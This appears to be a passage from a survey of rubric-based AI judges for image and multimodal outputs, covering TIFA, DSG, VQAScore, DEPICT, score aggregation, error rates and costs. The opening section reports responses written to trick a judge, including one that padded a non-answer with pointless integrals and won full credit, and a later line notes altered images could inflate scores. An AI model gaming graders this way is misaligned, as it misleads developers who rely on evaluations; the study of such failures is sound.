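To test the safeguards, Yu and colleagues wrote 1,000 bad responses, 250 of each of four kinds: responses that discussed the problem without giving a final answer, irrelevant responses, wrong but plausible responses, and attempts to trick the judge. The table shows accuracy on ordinary responses, then how often the judge gave undeserved credit to each kind of bad response.

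| Setting | Ordinary | No final answer | Irrelevant | Plausible | Trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Judge sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Targets no longer hidden | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No tools | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary responses barely changed, so a developer who tested only those would see no benefit from the safeguards. On bad responses, tools and hidden targets reduced undeserved credit by up to about four percentage points, though some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Even with every safeguard, the trick responses earned undeserved credit 18% of the time.

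One trick response was to a question about which of several books was the cheapest. It listed the prices, surrounded them with pointless integrals and limits, and claimed that the derivation confirmed the answer, but it never named a book. A judge without the tool gave it full credit because the judge found the $10 price of the book about Asia. When the judge used the tool, it found no title to copy out and gave the response zero.

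Hiding the image makes Yu and colleagues' judge more reliable, but it greatly weakened the step-by-step judge that Wang and colleagues tested. This is probably because Wang and colleagues' judge had only a general record of the picture as a reference, while Yu and colleagues' judge has the facts needed for each item or a tool that can supply them. Seeing the image would add little, and the judge might work out the answer from the picture and then credit the response with an answer the response doesn't contain.

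Yu and colleagues also used the rubrics to train Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three datasets. Its average scores over 15 benchmarks were 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 after training that rewarded only checkable final answers. For both methods, the team reported the saved version that scored best on those same benchmarks, so all six averages are probably somewhat high.

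## Checking generated images one question at a time

The prompt for a generated image lists what the image should show, so a judge can take its checklist from the prompt. Researchers have built judges this way since 2023. Other researchers use a single question about the whole prompt, and a method from October 2026 combines the two approaches.

### From prompt to questions

Developers had often used CLIPScore, which turns the prompt and the image into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. It is unreliable at counting objects and at recognising how they relate to each other. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, proposed a quiz about the image instead:

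1. A language model, GPT-3, splits the prompt into elements such as objects, colours, numbers and positions. It writes two questions for each element, one that should get a "yes" and one whose answer is the element itself.
2. A text-only model answers the questions from the prompt. If its answer differs from GPT-3's, the program discards the question.
3. A visual question-answering model answers the remaining questions from the image. The score is the share it gets right.

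For example, the prompt "a red cup to the left of two books" has five elements: "red", "cup", "to the left of", "two" and "books". With two questions for each element, there are ten questions in total. The questions for "two" might be "Are there two books?" and "How many books are there?"

People who checked 1,000 of the questions that passed the second step's filter found only seven unreasonable. TIFA's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore.

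### When one question depends on another

If the generated image shows a red vase to the left of two books, and no cup, a visual model may correctly answer that there is no cup, then answer "yes" when asked whether the cup is red. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports many such contradictions. In one case, a model answered that a picture contained no car, but also that the car was playing soccer.

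DSG has a language model break the prompt into the smallest facts that can be true or false, write a yes-or-no question for each, and record which questions depend on others. If the answer to a question is "no", every question that depends on it also counts as "no".

| Question | Depends on | Visual model's answer | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a cup? | – | No | No |
| 2. Are there books? | – | Yes | Yes |
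| 3. Is the cup red? | 1 | Yes | No |
| 4. Are there two books? | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Is the cup to the left of the books? | 1 and 2 | Yes | No |

Without the dependencies, the vase image would score 4/5, or 0.8, and TIFA could easily give it a similar score. With the dependencies, it scores 2/5, or 0.4. A variant of DSG leaves out questions 3 and 5 instead of failing them, which gives 2/3, or 0.67.

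Cho and colleagues compared these three rules on real generated images, using a visual model called PaLI:

| Rule for dependent questions | Answers that match people's | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Count as "no" | 73.8% | 0.571 |
| Leave out | 71.4% | 0.561 |
| Ignore dependencies | 65.2% | 0.570 |

Dependencies made individual answers more accurate but hardly changed how closely the overall scores matched human ratings. An image without the cup already loses a point, so also failing the questions about the cup's colour and position may seldom change its rank. Dependencies are therefore more useful for identifying what is wrong with an image than for ranking images.

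DSG also generates better questions. Experts who checked 30 prompts judged that 96.5% of its questions were about a single fact, compared with 78.5% for TIFA, and that 97.5% were unique, compared with 65.4%. Duplicate questions give one part of the prompt extra weight. With PaLI, DSG's questions had a much higher correlation than TIFA's (0.571 to 0.431), but with InstructBLIP, another visual model, TIFA's correlation was slightly higher (0.460 to 0.442).

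Good questions don't help if the visual model can't answer them. PaLI's answers matched people's on 83.6% of colour questions, 67.4% of counting questions and only 13.7% of questions about written text. If an image contained any text, PaLI almost always answered that the wording was right.

Some questions also have no clear answer. Prompts from real users often ask for qualities such as "highly detailed", and people disagree with each other and with the model about whether an image has them. On those prompts, the image generator Stable Diffusion v2.1 scored 89.7% when PaLI answered the questions and 46.9% when people did.

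### One question about the whole prompt

Splitting a prompt into questions can lose information. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, cite a prompt in which someone talks happily on the phone while another person sits angrily. DSG's questions for this prompt included "is the someone happy?", which doesn't identify either person.

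The same can happen with the cup if an image shows a white cup to the left of two books and a red cup to their right. A visual model could reasonably answer "yes" to all five questions in the table above, because there is a red cup and a cup on the left. The image would get full marks even though the red cup is on the wrong side.

Lin and colleagues therefore put the whole prompt into one question, which asks whether the figure shows "a red cup to the left of two books". Their method, VQAScore, uses the probability the model gives to the word "Yes" as the score, so the model doesn't have to write an answer.

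This keeps the colour and position attached to the same cup, and lets an uncertain model give 0.5. But the score doesn't show what is wrong. An image with a vase instead of a cup and an image with three books could both get 0.2.

### Which approach agrees better with people?

The original studies used different visual models, so their results can't settle the question. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) ran all the methods on the same model, Qwen3.5-27B. It used Soft-TIFA, a later variant of TIFA that averages the probability of "yes" over all the questions. The first three columns below give rank correlations with human ratings on three benchmarks, and the last gives accuracy on captions that contain a negation.

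| Method | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF-18K | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | 0.549 | 0.673 | 0.594 | 34.7% |
| Soft-TIFA | 0.546 | 0.762 | 0.636 | 19.1% |
| VQAScore | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 | 84.7% |
| DEPICT | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 | 86.9% |

Among the three older methods, VQAScore leads clearly on GenAI-Bench and slightly on RichHF-18K, while Soft-TIFA leads on TIFA160. GenAI-Bench and TIFA160 show the largest differences, but they may not be neutral. Lin and colleagues built GenAI-Bench around prompts that involve comparison, counting and logic, where a single question keeps the context. TIFA160 comes from the TIFA project.

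Asking a single question also worked better on Winoground, a test in which the judge has to match two easily confused captions to two images. VQAScore, which asks one question, matched everything correctly in 75.5% of cases, compared with 64.8% for Soft-TIFA and 44.5% for DSG.

The choice of model matters as much as the method. When Ramos and colleagues replaced VQAScore's original 2024 model with the small Qwen3-VL-4B, the method's correlation rose from 0.553 to 0.628 on GenAI-Bench and from 0.483 to 0.607 on RichHF-18K, but fell from 0.695 to 0.658 on TIFA160.

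Neither approach protects a judge from manipulation. Both depend on how a visual model processes the image, so an image altered to mislead the model could inflate either kind of score.

### When the right answer is "no"

DSG and Soft-TIFA did so badly on negation because they count "yes" as the right answer to every question. For the prompt "a table with no cup", the question might be "Is there a cup?", so an image that correctly leaves out the cup gets a "no" and loses the point.

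DEPICT asks each question twice, once about the image and once about the prompt alone, and rewards agreement between the answers:

agreement = P(yes from image) × P(yes from prompt) + P(no from image) × P(no from prompt)

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 from the image and 0.05 from the prompt, and "no" the rest. The agreement is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.86, while Soft-TIFA would score the same answer 0.1. DEPICT gives less weight to questions that the prompt doesn't clearly answer, then averages the result with a score for the whole prompt, computed the same way as VQAScore.

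Scoring by agreement alone, without the whole-prompt score, raised accuracy on negation from 19.1% to 88.3%. For ordinary prompts, the correlation rose from 0.546 to 0.671 on GenAI-Bench, stayed the same on TIFA160 and fell from 0.636 to 0.612 on RichHF-18K.

Adding the whole-prompt score gave DEPICT the highest correlation on all three benchmarks, but its lead over the best older method was statistically clear only on GenAI-Bench. It was slightly behind VQAScore on Winoground.

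Figurative prompts cause a similar problem. If a prompt describes a lawyer as a shark in the courtroom, checking for a shark rewards the wrong picture. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) replaces such checks with four multiple-choice questions per image, covering whether the intended subject is visible, whether the image avoids depicting the comparison literally, whether the scene is plausible, and whether the figurative meaning comes across.

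### Answering first and scoring afterwards

A judge that knows the prompt may answer from it instead of from the image. If the prompt is about a black cat and the question is what colour the cat is, the judge can answer "black" without looking. Tu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation for Text-to-image Generation*, a paper from the ACL 2025 conference, therefore separated answering from scoring. Their procedure has three steps:

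1. GPT-4o extracts the objects, their properties and their relations from the prompt, and writes questions about them. It also writes questions about how good each object looks.
2. It describes the image and answers the questions, without scoring anything.
3. It compares the answers with the prompt, explains each verdict and gives scores from 0 to 10, then combines them into an overall score.

Tu and colleagues removed or merged parts of this procedure and measured the rank correlation with human scores on 150 examples:

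| Version | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Full procedure | 0.505 |
| No written answers before scoring | 0.484 |
| No description of the image | 0.459 |
| Answering and scoring in one step | 0.404 |
| No extraction of objects and properties | 0.332 |

Extraction mattered most. Merging answering with scoring also hurt performance considerably, which fits the concern about answers leaking from the prompt. Leaving out the written answers made little difference, and with 150 examples that difference could be due to chance. The paper's text gives the benefit of written answers as 17%, but its table gives about 4%.

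GPT-4o is expensive to run, so the team used its evaluations of about 14,000 images to train MiniCPM-V-2.6, a small open model. Before training, this model could judge about as well as GPT-4o when given GPT-4o's list of things to check, but it couldn't write a good list itself. For a prompt about a kitchen sink full of dishes, it listed glasses and bowls and then kept repeating "spoon".

The trained judge reached a correlation of 0.580. The correlation was 0.392 when the judge learned to answer all the questions at once instead of one by one, and 0.482 when it learned to write explanations and scores together. Without a correction for uneven scores in the training data, where 43% of images had a score of 9, the correlation was 0.477.

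On the same test set, VQAScore reached 0.512, DSG 0.458 (0.470 when it ignored dependencies) and TIFA 0.325. The comparison favours the new judge, because the human raters followed the same framework and also scored how good the objects looked, which the older methods aren't designed to measure. On the benchmarks in *DEPICT*, the new judge scored below the original VQAScore on GenAI-Bench (0.500 against 0.553) and TIFA160 (0.601 against 0.695), and slightly above it on RichHF-18K.

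Decomposition helped the small model much more than the large one. With GPT-4o as the judge, the full procedure scored 0.557, while VIEScore, an older method that asks for a score directly, scored 0.555. With trained versions of MiniCPM, the full procedure scored 0.580 and VIEScore scored 0.510. A strong model may already do much of the decomposition without explicit instructions.

### Learning the criteria from preferred images

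A prompt specifies what an image should contain but rarely what makes one image look better than another. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) derives criteria for comparing images from as few as 100 pairs in which the preferred image is known.

For each pair, a model sees which image won and writes five candidate rubrics that explain why. In a separate call, a model checks whether each rubric leads to the right winner. About 87% pass on the first check, and a model revises the rest up to five times or discards them. A language model then merges the surviving rubrics into one, which the judge uses for every later comparison. The judge reads the whole rubric and picks the better image without scoring the items separately.

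The rubric raised accuracy for all three judges on all four benchmarks, by 1.7 to 6.3 points. On the text-to-image part of *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Qwen3-VL-8B went from 57.6% to 62.7%, GPT-5 from 70.5% to 74.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 75.1% to 78.9%.

Starting from more candidate rubrics per pair also helped. On HPDv3, another set of human preferences, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 67.2% without a rubric, 69.8% with one candidate per pair, 70.2% with five and 74.4% with twenty.

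A rubric written by one model can also help another model judge. Gemini scored 75.9% on HPDv3 without a rubric, 77.5% with one written by the much weaker Qwen3-VL-8B, and 79.2% with its own. In the main experiment, however, Gemini scored 78.3% with its own rubric, so differences of about a point may not mean much.

The rubric alone barely reduced position bias. Without it, Gemini chose correctly in 91.7% of HPDv3 pairs in their original order and 61.5% when the images were swapped. The rubric raised these figures only to 92.2% and 64.4%. They rose to 95.2% and 86.3% when the model that wrote the rubrics also received human-chosen examples with reasons for each preference. This averages about 91%, compared with 76.9% for HPSv3, a specialised model trained on human preferences. Given that gap, the test would be worth repeating on new data.

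The published text-to-image rubric has ten themes, including lighting, texture, anatomy, composition and legible text. They mostly concern visual quality, and none requires the judge to check the prompt's objects, numbers or positions one by one. A beautiful picture of a red cup to the right of three books could satisfy nearly all of them even if the prompt asked for a different number or position. The judge is given the prompt and may detect the mistake, but a rubric like this can't replace questions drawn from the prompt.

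The team also used the judge's choices to train image generators. On GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects with the right properties, FLUX.1-dev's score rose from 0.66 to 0.80 after training on choices Gemini made with the rubric. Training on Gemini's choices without the rubric raised it to 0.77, so the rubric accounts for 0.03 of the 0.14 gain.

### Responses that mix media

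Some requests call for several kinds of output. One prompt in *Modality Maturity Index* asks how to make soft chocolate chip cookies, with a list of ingredients and a tutorial video. The benchmark has separate rubric items for the text and the video, and the judge grades each medium without seeing the others.

To test the rubrics, the researchers gave three models tools for generating images, audio and video, and collected 1,499 outputs. Gemini 3 Flash graded them one rubric item at a time, and an output counted as correct only if it met every item. People judged the same outputs without seeing the rubric.

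| Medium | Agreement | Scott's π |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 70.9% | 0.34 |
| Image | 66.5% | 0.28 |
| Audio | 73.6% | 0.45 |
| Video | 74.4% | 0.31 |
| All | 70.8% | 0.41 |

Scott's π corrects for agreement by chance. The judge and the people each marked slightly more than half of the outputs as correct, so they would have agreed about half the time by chance. Their actual agreement was 21 percentage points higher, out of a possible 50, which gives a π of about 0.4. The strict pass rule isn't the main problem, because the best alternative threshold raised agreement only to 73.2%.

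In a small sample of disagreements, the researchers found that the judge sometimes failed good outputs because the rubric hadn't allowed for another valid way to meet the request. The outputs it wrongly passed were mostly edits that weren't faithful to the user's original image or video, even though the judge had received the original. The judge and the image, audio and video generators were all Google models, and the researchers can't rule out that the judge favoured outputs from its own model family.

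Judging each medium separately leaves no check on whether they agree. The cookie recipe could list butter while the video shows oil, and both could pass. Clear narration could also describe one step while a well-made video shows another. The researchers left out such checks because a judge would have to process even more combinations of media than the models that answer the prompts.

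## From item verdicts to scores, rankings and agreement

After a judge checks a response against a rubric, a rule must combine the verdicts into a score. The choice of rule can change which of two responses ranks higher, even when every verdict is correct.

### Four ways to combine the same verdicts

In the bicycle example, a response has to state in one sentence that March had the highest sales and that the shop sold 30 more bicycles then than in January (50 against 20). Two invented responses each have a fault:

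- **Response A:** March was highest. The shop sold 30 more bicycles than in January.
- **Response B:** March was highest with 50 bicycles, 25 more than the 20 sold in January.

| Item | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names March | 3 | Met | Met |
| Gives the difference as 30 | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Gives the sales for both months | 1 | Not met | Met |
| Answers in one sentence | 1 | Not met | Met |
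| Makes clear that the numbers are bicycles | 1 | Met | Met |

B wins on the plain mean, with 4/5 (0.80) against 3/5 (0.60). A wins on the weighted mean, with 7/9 (0.78) against 6/9 (0.67). If a response must pass every item, both fail and the result is a tie. If it must pass only the two items of weight 3, A passes and B fails.

The fourth method is to let the judge form its own overall score after checking the items, as the rubric-derivation prompt does. This score can't be calculated from the table. One judge might prefer A because the answer is right, and another B because it looks more complete. *KWBench* (2026), a text benchmark of professional tasks, keeps the judge from making such trade-offs by showing it one criterion at a time and combining the results with a formula.

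Some weighted rubrics also subtract points for errors. In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026), the score is the weight of the positive items met, minus the weight of the errors found, divided by the total positive weight. Negative scores become zero. If the bicycle rubric had a −3 item for stating a wrong number, B would drop from 6/9 to 3/9, because its one mistake would count twice.

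### What the choice of rule changes in practice

In published tests, the rule for turning verdicts into scores affected scores more than rankings. *VisualArtifactSpec 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI-made presentations, graphics, animations and web pages, kept the verdicts fixed and changed the rule in three ways. Crediting each passed check, instead of only groups in which every check passed, raised Claude Sonnet 5's score by 3.14 points. Converting middling quality ratings more generously raised GPT-6 Astra's by 7.31 points. All three changes left the eight configurations in the same order.

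On text, *From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that different weights gave no consistent improvement, and reported a gain of only 0.27 percentage points with one judge. But reversals like the one between A and B can cancel out in an average. They matter more in reinforcement learning, where the reward often depends on how responses to the same prompt compare.

Letting the judge decide the overall score made a larger difference in *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. Three judges ranked 16 models under two conditions. In one, each judge read a checklist but gave its own score from 1 to 10. In the other, it answered yes or no to every item and a program calculated the share of items met.

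| Method | Models with the same rank, least similar pair of judges | Items with unanimous verdicts | Average gap between neighbouring models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own score | 7 of 16 | – | 2.24 |
| Share of items met | 14 of 16 | 87.6% | 2.22 |
| Share met, after removing weak items | 16 of 16 | 83.8% | 3.26 |

In the last row, removing items that every model passed made the judges less unanimous, because those were the easiest items to agree on. But the rankings became identical. The rubric-derivation prompt also involved a trade-off, between sensitivity and stability.

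After Malaquias Junior and colleagues removed 34.9% of the items, the gaps between models widened by 47%, mostly because dividing the same differences by fewer items makes them larger. If every model had passed or failed all the removed items, the gaps would have widened by 54%. The perfect agreement on ranks also needs a test on new models, since the team chose which items to remove using the same judges and models. They did not compare the rankings with human ones.

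Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence when the judge returns probabilities instead of yes or no. Suppose meeting one item raises the judge's probability of "yes" from 0.1 to 0.9, while meeting another raises it from 0.4 to 0.6. Both verdicts are right, but meeting the first item raises the score four times as much. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) identifies this problem in rewards for training, and transforms the item scores before adding them up.

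### How errors accumulate

So far the verdicts have been correct, but real judges make mistakes. Suppose each check is right 90% of the time, whether or not the response meets the item, and the errors are independent. The chance that all ten verdicts are right is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 35%. The random error of the mean shrinks with the square root of the number of items:

| Items | All verdicts right | Random error of the mean (standard deviation) |
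|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.30 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.13 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.09 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.07 |
| 40 | 1% | 0.05 |

A longer rubric can therefore make the average score steadier but the verdict less reliable if every item must pass. With ten items, that rule would reject 65% of flawless responses and accept 4% of those with one real fault. If one failed item were allowed, the rule would accept 74% of flawless responses, but also 43% of those with one fault.

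The mean also has an error that adding more items doesn't remove. A response that meets every item scores 0.9 on average, because the judge wrongly fails a tenth of the items, and a response that meets none scores 0.1. The scores are too close to the middle, but this judge would still rank responses well because better ones score higher on average.

Accuracy can exceed 90% in practice. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, automatic answers matched the majority of three annotators on 348 of 365 questions, or 95.3%. At that rate, ten independent answers would all be right 62% of the time. A modest gain in accuracy per item greatly increases the chance that the whole list is right. On 117 questions that called for specific evidence from the image, agreement was 68.4% when the judge answered directly and 91.5% when the procedure grounded its answer in that evidence. Ten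 independent answers would all be right about 2% of the time at the first rate and 41% at the second.

Assuming independent errors is also a simplification, because one mistake, such as the misread March bar, can make several verdicts wrong. If the errors on any two items have a correlation of 0.3, the random error of a ten-item mean is 0.18 instead of 0.09, and adding more items cannot bring it below 0.16. However, correlated errors make it more likely that all ten verdicts are right, because the mistakes are concentrated in fewer responses.

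An automatic judge's errors can also grow as the models it grades improve. Kamath, Hu and Ghazvininejad (2025) found that scores on GenEval, an older test of generated images, had drifted from human scores by as much as 17.7%. GenEval's image-recognition tools were no longer reliable on pictures from newer generators. Averaging over more images wouldn't correct an error that mostly goes in one direction.

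### Good ranking and unreliable scores

*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* measures how much a single score reveals about the human one. It covers three judges and 5,717 responses from the 2024 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, each with one person's score from 1 to 5. The method, called conformal prediction, has three steps:

1. Record the probability that the judge gives to each of the five possible scores.
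2. On half of the responses, use the human scores to learn how these probabilities relate to them and how large the errors are.
3. For each response in the other half, calculate a range, designed so that 90% of the ranges include the human score.

The whole scale is four points wide, so a range of that width says nothing. The table shows the average width for some of the 14 datasets, and LLaVA-Critic's correlation with human scores:

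| Dataset | LLaVA-Critic-7B | Phi-4 (15B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correlation, LLaVA-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AesBench (beauty of images) | 2.08 | 1.98 | 2.14 | 0.402 |
| WIT (Wikipedia images) | 2.38 | 2.48 | 2.39 | 0.164 |
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 2.43 | 2.51 | 2.40 | 0.362 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 3.08 | 3.52 | 2.83 | 0.507 |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 3.37 | 3.42 | 3.39 | 0.376 |
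| InfographicsVQA (infographics) | 3.50 | 3.58 | 2.93 | 0.411 |
| All 14 | 3.05 | 3.13 | 2.85 | 0.402 |

For LLaVA-Critic, the ranges cover 52% of the scale on AesBench and 88% on infographics. The paper's abstract gives about 40% and 70% because it divides their widths by five points instead of four.

LLaVA-Critic's correlation was highest on charts, where its ranges were wide, and much lower on WIT, where they were narrower. The paper's explanation is that ranking needs only the right order, while scoring also needs the right distances between scores. This can't be the whole explanation, because the second step learns from human scores and can correct for a judge that is consistently too generous or gives scores that are too close together.

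The spread of the human scores may matter more. Correlation depends on the size of a judge's errors relative to that spread, while the width of a range depends only on the errors. Suppose the human scores on one dataset have a standard deviation of 1.1 and correlate with the judge's scores at 0.5. If the errors are normally distributed, the 90% range would be about 3.1 points wide. On a dataset with a standard deviation of 0.75 and a correlation of 0.16, it would be about 2.4 points wide. The judge would rank outputs better on the first dataset but leave more uncertainty about each score.

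"Can rank" is also generous. A correlation of 0.507 is moderate, and the best one reported for Gemini on a single dataset was 0.600.

All three judges scored bad responses too high and excellent ones too low. When a person gave a 1, LLaVA-Critic's score was 1.73 points too high on average, Phi-4's 1.98 and Gemini's 0.89. When a person gave a 5, the judges' scores were 0.74 to 1.04 points too low. Random errors alone would produce some of this, because a score can't go below 1 or above 5. Phi-4's average error over all responses was only +0.08, despite large errors at both ends.

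The 90% target is also an average. For responses that people scored 1, LLaVA-Critic's ranges included the human score only 53% of the time, or 88.9% after the researchers adjusted the ranges to whole-number scores. The ranges would therefore be least reliable for a developer who wants to catch bad responses.

Ranges were much narrower on Polaris, a set of image captions scored by several annotators, where LLaVA-Critic's averaged 0.68 points, with a correlation of 0.906. The paper attributes this to a clearer task and cleaner human scores, but both changed at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The judge also matters, since Phi-4's ranges on a smaller sample of Polaris were 3.60 points wide. Pooling the probabilities from all three judges didn't help on the 2024 benchmark, where it gave a width of 3.14, compared with 2.85 for Gemini alone.

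A side test with LLaVA-Critic compared the main prompt, which asks for an analysis first, with one that doesn't. Asking for the analysis first slightly raised the correlation, from 0.380 to 0.402, but slightly lowered exact agreement with human scores, from 33.9% to 32.2%.

For tasks with wide ranges, the paper recommends comparing responses instead of relying on their scores. However, checklists in *Judge Anything* improved scoring more than they improved pairwise choices.

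### Yes-or-no items and partial credit

The grading scale for each item also affects agreement. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on text reports from three AI research agents. Experts wrote 2,593 rubric items for 101 tasks, and nine annotators labelled items as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same reports.

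The judges' macro-F1 against human labels was 0.53 to 0.57 on the three-level scale and 0.72 to 0.76 on a yes-or-no scale. Macro-F1 gives every label equal weight.

The comparison favours the yes-or-no scale because Sharma and colleagues created that scale by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". If a person chose "partially" and the judge chose "not", they disagreed on the first scale but agreed on the second, though neither had judged the item again. Random guessing would also score about 0.50 with two equally common labels but only 0.33 with three. As a share of the possible improvement over guessing, the midpoints of the results are about 0.48 for two labels and 0.33 for three, so the yes-or-no scale may still have a smaller advantage. A fairer test would ask people and judges for new yes-or-no verdicts.

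Partial credit didn't change the order of the three agents. Gemini's agent scored 0.677 with it and 0.615 without it, OpenAI's scored 0.664 and 0.597, and Perplexity's scored 0.566 and 0.487. A developer who only needs a ranking would lose little by using yes-or-no items here, but one who wants to reward half-correct responses in training would lose information.

The wording of items had a large effect too. Short examples raised yes-or-no macro-F1 by one to three points, but when a language model expanded the human-written items with qualifiers and examples, macro-F1 fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56.

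### When judges agree with each other but not with people

If several judges disagree about an item, its wording may be unclear, and a developer might rewrite it until they agree. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this approach on text with a panel of Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

An editor model, also Claude Opus 5.5, split each rubric into clauses. The judges applied the clauses to a fifth of the data, and the editor rewrote the ones they disagreed on most. The editor never saw human scores. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other clauses in the same way. The panel then scored the remaining data.

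Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among the judges, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The human measures differ between datasets, so only the direction of change is comparable. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Dataset | Change in agreement among judges (alpha) | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval: 400 news summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
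| HealthBench: 1,000 items from medical conversations | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR: 360 items from dialogues | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

Only the rise in agreement among judges on SummEval met the study's standard for an effect. On that dataset, alpha was also 0.074 higher than with the control edits, so choosing the disputed clauses mattered. The fall in human agreement on HealthBench was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

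The control edits gave slightly better agreement with human raters than the targeted edits on all three datasets, but the intervals for the difference all included zero. Han and Kim suggest that when the editor clarified an ambiguous clause, it chose a reading that the judges then shared but the human raters had not used. They recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original annotator instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

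The null results are less informative than the result on SummEval. On HealthBench, the edited criteria applied to only 15% of the scored items. Three of the five judges also came from the same company as the editor, so another panel might respond differently to the editor's wording.

One HealthBench criterion passes a response only if it does not ask the user follow-up questions. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response had asked such questions and so should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. Phrasing items so that "yes" always means the response did well would probably prevent some of these errors.

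Judges also make the same mistakes without any rewriting. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared language-model judges with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. On all seven datasets of graded text items, the judges agreed more with each other than with human labels. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Adding judges to a panel therefore removes less error than it would if their errors were independent.

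### Whose agreement counts

People may also disagree with each other for good reasons. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied images on which US and Chinese raters were likely to differ. For example, it describes convenience-store food as a sign of low quality in the United States but a source of fresh, reliable meals in mainland China.

In one study, researchers generated 626 images of food, fashion and architecture, half with American content and half with mainland Chinese content. Five US and five Chinese raters answered an evaluative question about each image on a five-point scale. Agreement was high within each group, with an alpha of 0.86 for the US raters and 0.74 for the Chinese raters. The two groups' scores had a correlation of −0.12 and differed by 1.77 points on average. Both groups recognised which culture an image represented, so they disagreed about how to rate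 it.

Six multimodal models, three from US companies and three from Chinese ones, then answered the same questions. They were evaluating images directly, not another model's responses. The table shows their average distance from each group's scores:

| Images | Distance from US raters | Distance from Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| American content | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese content | 1.83 | 0.94 |
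| All | 1.37 | 1.03 |

The models' scores seem closer to the Chinese raters' overall, partly because the models rarely gave a 1 or a 2. US raters gave low scores to many of the Chinese images, while Chinese raters were more favourable, so any generous judge would come closer to the Chinese raters. Telling the models to answer as an American moved their scores toward those of the US raters but left a gap. The home country of the model's developer made a difference of only about 0.1 points.

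These figures don't measure how much Americans and Chinese people disagree in general, because the team chose many of the images to divide the groups and ten raters are too few to represent two countries. But the study shows why a single figure for human agreement can mislead. If one group gives an image 1 and the other gives it 5, a judge that gives 3 matches the average exactly but agrees with neither group. Lee, Sharma and colleagues recommend reporting agreement with each group separately.

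### What the extra checks cost

Checking each criterion separately multiplies the number of calls, but the cost doesn't always rise by the same factor. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, judging one criterion per call cost $1.84 with Luna, compared with $1.01 for judging whole rubrics. *Prosa* puts all the items for a response into one call, and evaluating a new model on its 981 remaining questions costs about $2.10 with Gemini 3 Flash. Han and Kim made 129,770 requests with five judges and six versions of each rubric, and their evaluation calls cost $236.69.

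In reinforcement learning, the judge has to repeat its work for every group of responses. *MatrixReward* (2026), which trains models on open-ended text, measured the cost of several methods:

| Method | Calls per group | Judge tokens in training | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, one call per rubric item | 112 | 2.00 billion | 63.02 |
| Pairwise, all items in one call | 28 | 0.52 billion | 62.23 |
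| Separate scores (SAW) | 8 | 0.07 billion | 57.42 |
| Separate scores (DAPO) | 8 | 0.07 billion | 56.09 |

Eight responses make 28 pairs, and four rubric items per pair would give the 112 calls. Checking the items separately used nearly four times as many tokens and gained 0.79 points. Switching from separate scores to pairwise comparison produced a much larger gain, although the training methods also differed in other ways.

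For generated images, judging time grows with the number of things to check. *NegT2IBench* (2026), which tests prompts about what an image should and shouldn't contain, has an average of 4.66 questions per image. The benchmark's own checker is an object detector that runs only once per image, however many elements the prompt has. The model judges that agreed with people about as well as this checker did took 0.49 to 3.29 seconds per image.

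A developer could also give every item to a cheap judge and send only the ones it is uncertain about to an expensive judge. Across the text tests in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the two decision models. But even with ideal thresholds for passing items on, combining cheap and expensive judges raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, because the expensive judges repeat many of the cheap ones' errors.
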